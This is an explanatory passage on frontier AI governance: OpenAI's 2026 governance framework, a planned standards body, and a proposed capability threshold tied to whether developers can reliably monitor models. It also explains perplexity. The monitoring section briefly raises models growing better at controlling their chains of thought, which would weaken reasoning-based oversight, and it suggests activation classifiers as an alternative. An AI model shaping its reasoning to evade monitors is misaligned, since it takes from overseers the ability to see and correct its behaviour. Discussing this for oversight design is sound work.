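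Laws and official codes now supplement companies' own frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework (OpenAI, 2026) that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI has also argued for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigor of safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This suggests that companies do not yet share such definitions or baselines.

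Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may write some of these standards themselves. Mowshowitz reports that they plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### A threshold based on monitoring

On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behavior. If models keep getting better at controlling their chains of thought, developers might in practice have to rely on activations to meet this standard. A classifier that reads them and has a good record might be enough, even without an explanation of the mechanism.

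To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values therefore indicate better prediction, but they don't show what a model will do with its abilities.

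InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure's values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.
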